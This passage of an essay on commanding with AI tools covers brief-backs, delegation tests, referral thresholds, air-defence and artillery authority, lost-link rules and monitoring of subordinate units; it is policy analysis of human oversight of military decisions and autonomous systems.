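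Suppose the battalion commander's draft for B Company had asked only for a "usable" bridge and had listed "destroy the enemy" without any condition. Two questions put to both the captain and the software might have produced these answers:

| Question | Battalion commander's answer | Captain | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enemy withdraws at midnight. What now? | Stay at the bridge | Stay at the bridge | Pursue with one platoon |
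| The bridge can carry only trucks. What now? | Find a crossing for the tanks | Keep holding the bridge | No answer: required load not stated |

In the first row, the software's answer is a reasonable interpretation of the draft, because the bridge is safe, the company is fit, and destroying the enemy comes next on the list. The captain understood the commander better, perhaps from experience, but might have accepted the software's advice when tired at midnight. In the second row, the captain has misunderstood, and the software's blank shows why. The commander can fix both problems before anyone moves by adding "where that protects the bridge" and "fit for tanks". The commander would have missed the first problem by asking only the captain. If the captain's and the software's answers had matched each other but not the commander's, the most likely cause would have been the wording of the order.

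A correct brief-back does not prove that the software can do the job. Nichols (2026) applies mission command to dozens of AI agents as a hobby, and argues in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that commanders should qualify agents on real tasks before trusting them with an intent. Nichols cites tests in which Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that takes a person 30 hours, but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. An agent could likewise explain the river order correctly and then misread a simple grid reference.

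Brief-backs also take time. Asking four captains two questions each, at a minute per answer, takes eight minutes. That is about 2% of a six-hour interval between updates, but more than a quarter of a half-hour one. A headquarters that often rewrites its intent to keep pace with its companies may have no time left to check whether they understood it.

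## Which decisions should be delegated, and when should they go back up?

A headquarters that has no time to check every brief-back can't make every decision either, so it must choose which ones should come up to it. The usual advice is to delegate as far down as possible. General Charles Brown, then the U.S. Air Force's chief of staff, told leaders to push decisions to the "lowest competent, capable level", according to DVIDS, the U.S. military's media service. Who is competent depends on the decision. The captain at the bridge is the best person to decide where B Company's drone should look, but is poorly placed to judge whether C Company needs the mortars more.

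### Five tests for a decision

A captain should have the most freedom over decisions that the company can reverse. The company can call back a drone sent to the wrong ford, but not a shell it has fired. Many decisions are reversible only up to a point, and an order can delegate them up to that point. The captain might send a platoon to the ford without asking, for example, but need approval before it enters the water.

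Decisions that could kill civilians or widen a war belong with higher commanders, who are more likely to know about a ceasefire. The rules of engagement often reserve these decisions for them anyway. Decisions that affect neighbouring units belong with somebody who can see all of those units, or with the neighbours jointly. Either level can have the better information, since a platoon can see the children in a yard and a headquarters knows the next company's plan. The harm caused by delay is nearly always a reason to let the person on the spot decide.

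For B Company at its bridge, the five tests might give this result:

| Decision | Reversible? | Civilian or political danger | Effect on neighbours | Who knows more | Cost of delay | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a drone to watch a ford | Yes | Low | Low | Company | Moderate | Platoon leader |
| Change a route inside the company's area | Mostly | Low | Low | Company | High under fire | Platoon leader, who reports it |
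| Change a route to cross C Company's area | Until the platoon enters | Low | High | Each company knows half | Moderate | Both captains, or battalion if they disagree |
| Claim the battalion's last smoke rounds | No | Low | High | Battalion | Moderate | Battalion, by a priority it sets beforehand |
| Fire back at a machine gun in open ground | No | Low | Low | Platoon | Very high | Platoon leader |
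| Attack a planned target near a village | No | High | Low | Company sees the building, headquarters has the records | Usually low | The level in the rules of engagement, after asking whoever can see the target |
| Strike across a ceasefire line | No | Very high | High | Senior headquarters | Usually low | Senior headquarters |

The tests can conflict. If the machine gun is in a farmhouse with a family inside, the shot is irreversible and may kill civilians, but the platoon knows the most about the situation and each minute of delay may get a soldier killed. The platoon leader will have to decide, because a colonel could not do it in time. Battalion can help only beforehand, through training and clear limits, so it should devote more of its preparation to decisions that are both dangerous and urgent than to those that are only dangerous.

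AI tools can change which level of command knows more and how long it takes a unit to consult its superiors. But a shell still can't be recalled once it is fired, and just as many neighbouring units need the same guns.

### When to ask

A simple calculation weighs the cost of delay against the cost of mistakes. Suppose a captain gets a certain kind of decision wrong 8% of the time and battalion gets it wrong 3% of the time. A mistake costs *C*, and waiting for battalion's answer costs *D*. A local decision then has an expected cost of 0.08*C*, and a referral costs 0.03*C* + *D*. The captain should refer the decision when:

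> 0.05*C* > *D*, which means *C* > 20*D*

If battalion takes ten minutes to answer, the captain should refer a choice of supply route only when the wrong route would delay the trucks by more than 200 minutes. The captain should therefore choose without asking battalion if the wrong route might hold up the trucks for two hours, but refer the choice if it might strand them until the following night.

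AI can change any of these numbers:

| What AI does | Captain's error | Battalion's error | Delay | Refer when *C* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% | 3% | *D* | 20*D* |
| Helps the captain decide | 5% | 3% | *D* | 50*D* |
| Helps battalion decide | 8% | 1% | *D* | 14*D* |
| Helps both decide | 5% | 1% | *D* | 25*D* |
| Halves the time a referral takes | 8% | 3% | *D*/2 | 10*D* |
| Helps the captain and halves the time | 5% | 3% | *D*/2 | 25*D* |

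If an army gives its captains better software and also speeds up its network, the two changes largely cancel out, much as the two kinds of technology did in the factories. The army ends up at 25*D*, close to where it started.

The rule depends on the gap between the two error rates, so a small mistake in either rate can change the threshold a lot. Suppose a supplier's tests show that its software cuts captains' error rate to 5%, but the true figure in rain and smoke is 7%. The gap is then four points instead of two, and captains should refer decisions above 25*D*, not 50*D*. If captains do achieve 5% but battalion, working from old reports, is also wrong 5% of the time, every referral wastes time.

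Nobody is likely to know these rates well. By a common statistical standard, it takes about 1,500 decisions at each level to tell a 5% error rate from a 3% one, and Shattuck and Woods had 32 decisions in all. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing whether a new tool should raise or lower the threshold than for setting it.

An average error rate also doesn't show which cases are hard. The captain's 8% could combine a 2% error rate in the two-thirds of situations that are familiar with a 20% rate in the rest. If battalion is wrong 3% of the time in both, the captain should never refer a familiar decision but should refer an unfamiliar one whenever *C* exceeds about 6*D*. Knowing when a situation is unfamiliar may help more than lowering the average error rate. Software could flag cases unlike those it was trained on, but a tool that presents good and bad advice with equal confidence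 would make unfamiliar situations harder to recognise.

The delay also depends on other captains. If all four companies refer more decisions, battalion answers more slowly, just as the artillery battery did, and *D* rises for everyone. The formula also doesn't excuse a captain from a legal duty, and an attack that the law forbids remains forbidden however harmful the wait.

### How air defence and artillery do it

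Air defence crews have had to share out decisions in this way for decades, because an incoming missile may leave them less than a minute to act. The U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022) describes the American system, in which a weapons control status governs what a crew may shoot at. Under "weapons hold" the crew may fire only in self-defence or on orders from a higher command, under "weapons tight" only at targets it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at anything it has not positively identified as friendly.

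The level of control determines who may approve an engagement, from the air defence commander for the whole theatre down to the leader of a single team, and it can differ by type of target. American crews in the smallest units can usually decide to engage drones and cruise missiles themselves, while authority to engage piloted aircraft normally stays with a sector headquarters or higher. This fits the five tests well, because a cruise missile leaves little time to decide and carries no crew, while a piloted aircraft may be friendly.

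The label on a target also helps determine who decides. If a computer mistakes an aircraft for a missile, as a Patriot's did with a British Tornado in 2003, the decision can fall to people who were authorised to fire only at missiles. Mixed attacks make labelling harder. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six aircrew survived. CENTCOM said then that the cause was under investigation, so the incident may have had nothing to do with who held the authority to fire.

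The mode of control is a separate setting that determines how closely the higher headquarters takes part. In the centralised mode, the headquarters approves each shot, while in the decentralised mode it watches and steps in only when necessary. A crew that has lost voice, data and text links operates autonomously under the latest rules it received.

A sensible delegation can outlast the reason for it, as happened with the Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003. According to Brookings, they deployed expecting heavy missile attacks, which would have required them to act with relative autonomy. They made only 11 launches in the campaign. A rule that returned authority to a higher headquarters after a few quiet hours would have suited the actual conditions.

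The U.S. Navy's Phalanx gun has more freedom than any of these crews. It detects fast incoming objects and shoots at them without human permission (Defense One, 2025). A mistake over open water is unlikely to kill bystanders, but similar autonomy is now spreading to drone defences on land, where there may be a village behind the target.

Another air defence rule would transfer easily to AI tools. Subordinate commanders may raise the air-raid warning level for their own area but may not lower it. Similarly, a captain could be allowed to tighten the software's limits immediately but have to ask before loosening them.

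Artillery staffs delegate authority to fire by drawing lines and areas on the map. Artillery units may fire beyond a coordinated fire line without further coordination. To fire into a no-fire area, they normally need approval from the headquarters that established it. When two friendly forces are moving towards each other, neither may fire across the restrictive fire line between them without the other's agreement. Software can check a target against all of these instantly, provided its map is current.

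American units also often let a request for fire pass through intermediate headquarters and treat silence as consent. This saves time if those headquarters are listening, but on a failing network silence may only mean that a radio is dead. A digital version should require an automatic receipt from each headquarters before it treats silence as approval.

### Authority that widens, expires and returns

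The U.S. Air Force's *Command and Control* (2025) describes "conditions-based authorities", which commanders write into plans and which often last for a limited time. Commanders generally delegate further down when the enemy disrupts communications and keep more authority when the links are good. The Air Force warns that subordinates with too little authority may exceed it, presumably because they have to act anyway, and that those with too much may produce chaotic, uncoordinated operations. *Evolving the Command and Control of Airpower* similarly proposes that a central commander specify conditional authorities and delegate them to lower echelons.

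The Air Force also criticises recent operations in which subordinates could act only when a condition on a list occurred. It wants them to have more latitude than that. The two positions are compatible if the conditions determine who holds an authority and the commander's intent guides how they use it. For B Company, a conditional delegation might look like this:

| Situation | What the captain may do |
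|---|---|
| Link to battalion works | Move within the company's area, and ask battalion for smoke |
| Link down for ten minutes | Use up to 20 of the battalion's last 40 smoke rounds |
| Link down for two hours | Also direct the engineers and trucks waiting at the bridge |
| Link returns | Report, and hand the smoke and the engineers back to battalion |
| 04:00 without new orders | Extra authority ends; stay in place and start no attacks |
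| At all times | No shells within 200 metres of the clinic |

A lost-link rule can prevent the conflict in the earlier example, where two companies each reserved all 40 smoke rounds during an outage. If each company may use only 20 once the link fails, their total can't exceed 40, whatever their maps show. But one company may run out while the other has 20 rounds it doesn't need.

The ten-minute wait stops authority from switching back and forth when the link is unreliable. The expiry time works without a link because battalion and company can both read a clock. Battalion needs a fixed time because it can't tell whether a silent company has a broken radio, is hiding or has been destroyed.

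An enemy who knows the rule can widen the captain's authority by jamming the link. The extra powers should therefore be ones that do limited harm if the enemy triggers them on purpose, such as using a fixed share of the smoke, and should not include permission to attack new kinds of target. When the link returns and battalion takes back authority, actions already under way should continue unless battalion stops them, so that a platoon halfway across a river does not have to stop in the water and wait for approval.

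Lost-link rules must also cover cases in which machines identify the same target differently. In a scenario from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, two loitering munitions (drones that circle until they attack) from different manufacturers approach the same vehicle. One classifies it as an enemy tank and the other as a friendly personnel carrier, both with high confidence. Jamming prevents them from contacting a person, and their batteries are running low. If the two are equally reliable, the chance that the vehicle is hostile is about even, and attacking makes sense only if letting a tank escape would be worse than killing a friendly crew. In most missions it would not be, so the commander can order in advance that the munitions not attack when their identifications conflict.

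### Varying the human role

Annett (2026) also argues, in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, an essay published by the U.S. National Defense University, that authority should move among three human positions according to tempo, uncertainty and escalation risk. Someone in the loop controls a decision directly, someone on the loop supervises a machine and can step in, and someone near the loop continuously influences the machine's thresholds, its purpose and how it frames the choices.

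Those conditions often call for opposite responses. When Soviet officers saw an American U-2 over Cuba in 1962, the tempo was a reason to decide on the spot, but the risk of escalation was a reason to wait for Moscow. Annett does not say which should take priority.

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025), an earlier account of the same model, called SYNTHComm, gives a more definite answer. Software would have more latitude to gather intelligence and classify sensor data, but a person would have to evaluate and approve the choice of a target and the attack. Field supervisors could override recommendations or halt the system, and an archive would record what the machine and its operators did. Annett and Giordano concede that human approval causes some delay but argue that it allows better judgement.

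This division is clear, but the extra latitude for intelligence work may not be justified. At Minab the fatal mistake was an outdated record of a building, and the final human approval did not catch it. Under the five tests, changing a building's status would count as a serious decision in its own right, though it looks clerical, because a strike may later depend on it. Requiring a person to approve every engagement would also rule out the way Phalanx works now.

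In *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment*, Galey (2026), a U.S. Air Force major, recommends separating information from permission. The recommendation draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of coupling, or how strongly the parts of a system depend on one another. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so a small failure can spread. Galey wants forces to share information tightly but keep decisions loosely coupled, with commanders delegating authority before an operation starts.

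The main example is the Battle of Britain in 1940. Radar stations and ground observers fed a shared picture of German raids. Group headquarters, one level above the sectors, usually decided which squadrons to send, and local sector stations guided the fighters towards the raids without waiting for London. This kept scarce aircraft under a higher commander and left the interception to people closer to it. The table for B Company divides decisions about smoke and routes in the same way.

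Galey's other cases, including the Normandy landings, also support delegating in advance, but most were campaigns that went well, so they can't show how often the same arrangement failed. No published trial appears to have compared SYNTHComm or Galey's approach with a fixed division of authority.

### Signs that a force is coming apart

A commander who delegates more needs some way to notice when units stop working together. No single sign is reliable, because each has an innocent explanation:

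| Sign | How battalion could measure it | Innocent explanation | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting requests | Count claims by two units on the same guns, road or airspace | There is a shortage | Staffs resolve such conflicts routinely, but apparently not as a warning sign |
| Divergent maps | Compare important entries on each tablet, and their age | A company is keeping radio silence | Software can compare copies, but no field trial of this use appears to be public |
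| Actions outside the intent | Ask captains to explain a few decisions chosen at random | The captain had a better idea | Shattuck and Woods did something similar with simulated decisions |
| Unusual override rates | Count how often leaders reject the software's advice | The software is very good or very bad | Yes, in experiments and in a civilian inspections department |
| Drift when links fail | Disconnect companies during an exercise and compare their decisions | The scenario was unusually hard | Forces practise without links, but apparently have not published this comparison |

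The U.S. Air Force recommends several checks on delegated authority, including regular reviews, back-briefs and a quick process for resolving conflicts. It acknowledges in a footnote that it had no mechanisms for preventing misunderstandings of that authority. These checks were therefore proposals with no record of results as of January 2025.

Override rates are particularly easy to misread. The lieutenant in the earlier example, who rejects 70% of bad advice and 10% of good advice, has an override rate of 13% when the software is wrong 5% of the time. A lieutenant who rejects advice at random 13% of the time has the same rate but catches only 13% of the bad advice. To tell them apart, trainers have to plant some wrong recommendations in an exercise and see who rejects them.

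Exercises with cut communication links would probably reveal the most, because that is when companies lose coordination with each other. U.S. Air Force doctrine on mission command already calls for training airmen to carry out missions when isolated from higher decision-makers. Nichols would build trust in AI agents the same way, by watching how they perform when they lose contact with their commander.

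A battalion could disconnect its companies without warning for an hour, then count the conflicting claims and the decisions its commander would not have accepted. It could also test whether AI tools make the companies diverge faster by switching the tools off in half of them, then swapping the two groups for the next exercise. That would be much better evidence than the speed figures from the NGC2 trials.

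### The cost of watching

The same monitoring gives senior officers more chances to interfere. Galey warns against assuming that being able to observe means having to decide, and argues that a network becomes harmful when it turns into a system for granting permission.

False alarms make needless interference more likely. Suppose a company makes 180 decisions in six hours, and 1% of them work against the commander's intent. A monitor that flags 90% of those and 5% of the sound ones would produce between 10 and 11 alerts, fewer than two of them real. With four such companies, the battalion commander would get an alert about every eight and a half minutes. Intervening each time would mean interrupting five or six sound decisions for every bad one.

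Battalion can reduce the harm by monitoring conflicts between companies and ignoring most of what each does inside its own area. When two captains claim the same road, the software can alert both of them first, and alert battalion only if they don't settle it within a few minutes. Battalion should then ask a question before giving an order, unless a strike near civilians or something equally irreversible is about to happen.

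The record should also include the commander's interventions. If a colonel steps in 40 times during an exercise and improves the result twice, the problem is at battalion level, and another display of what the captains are doing won't fix it.
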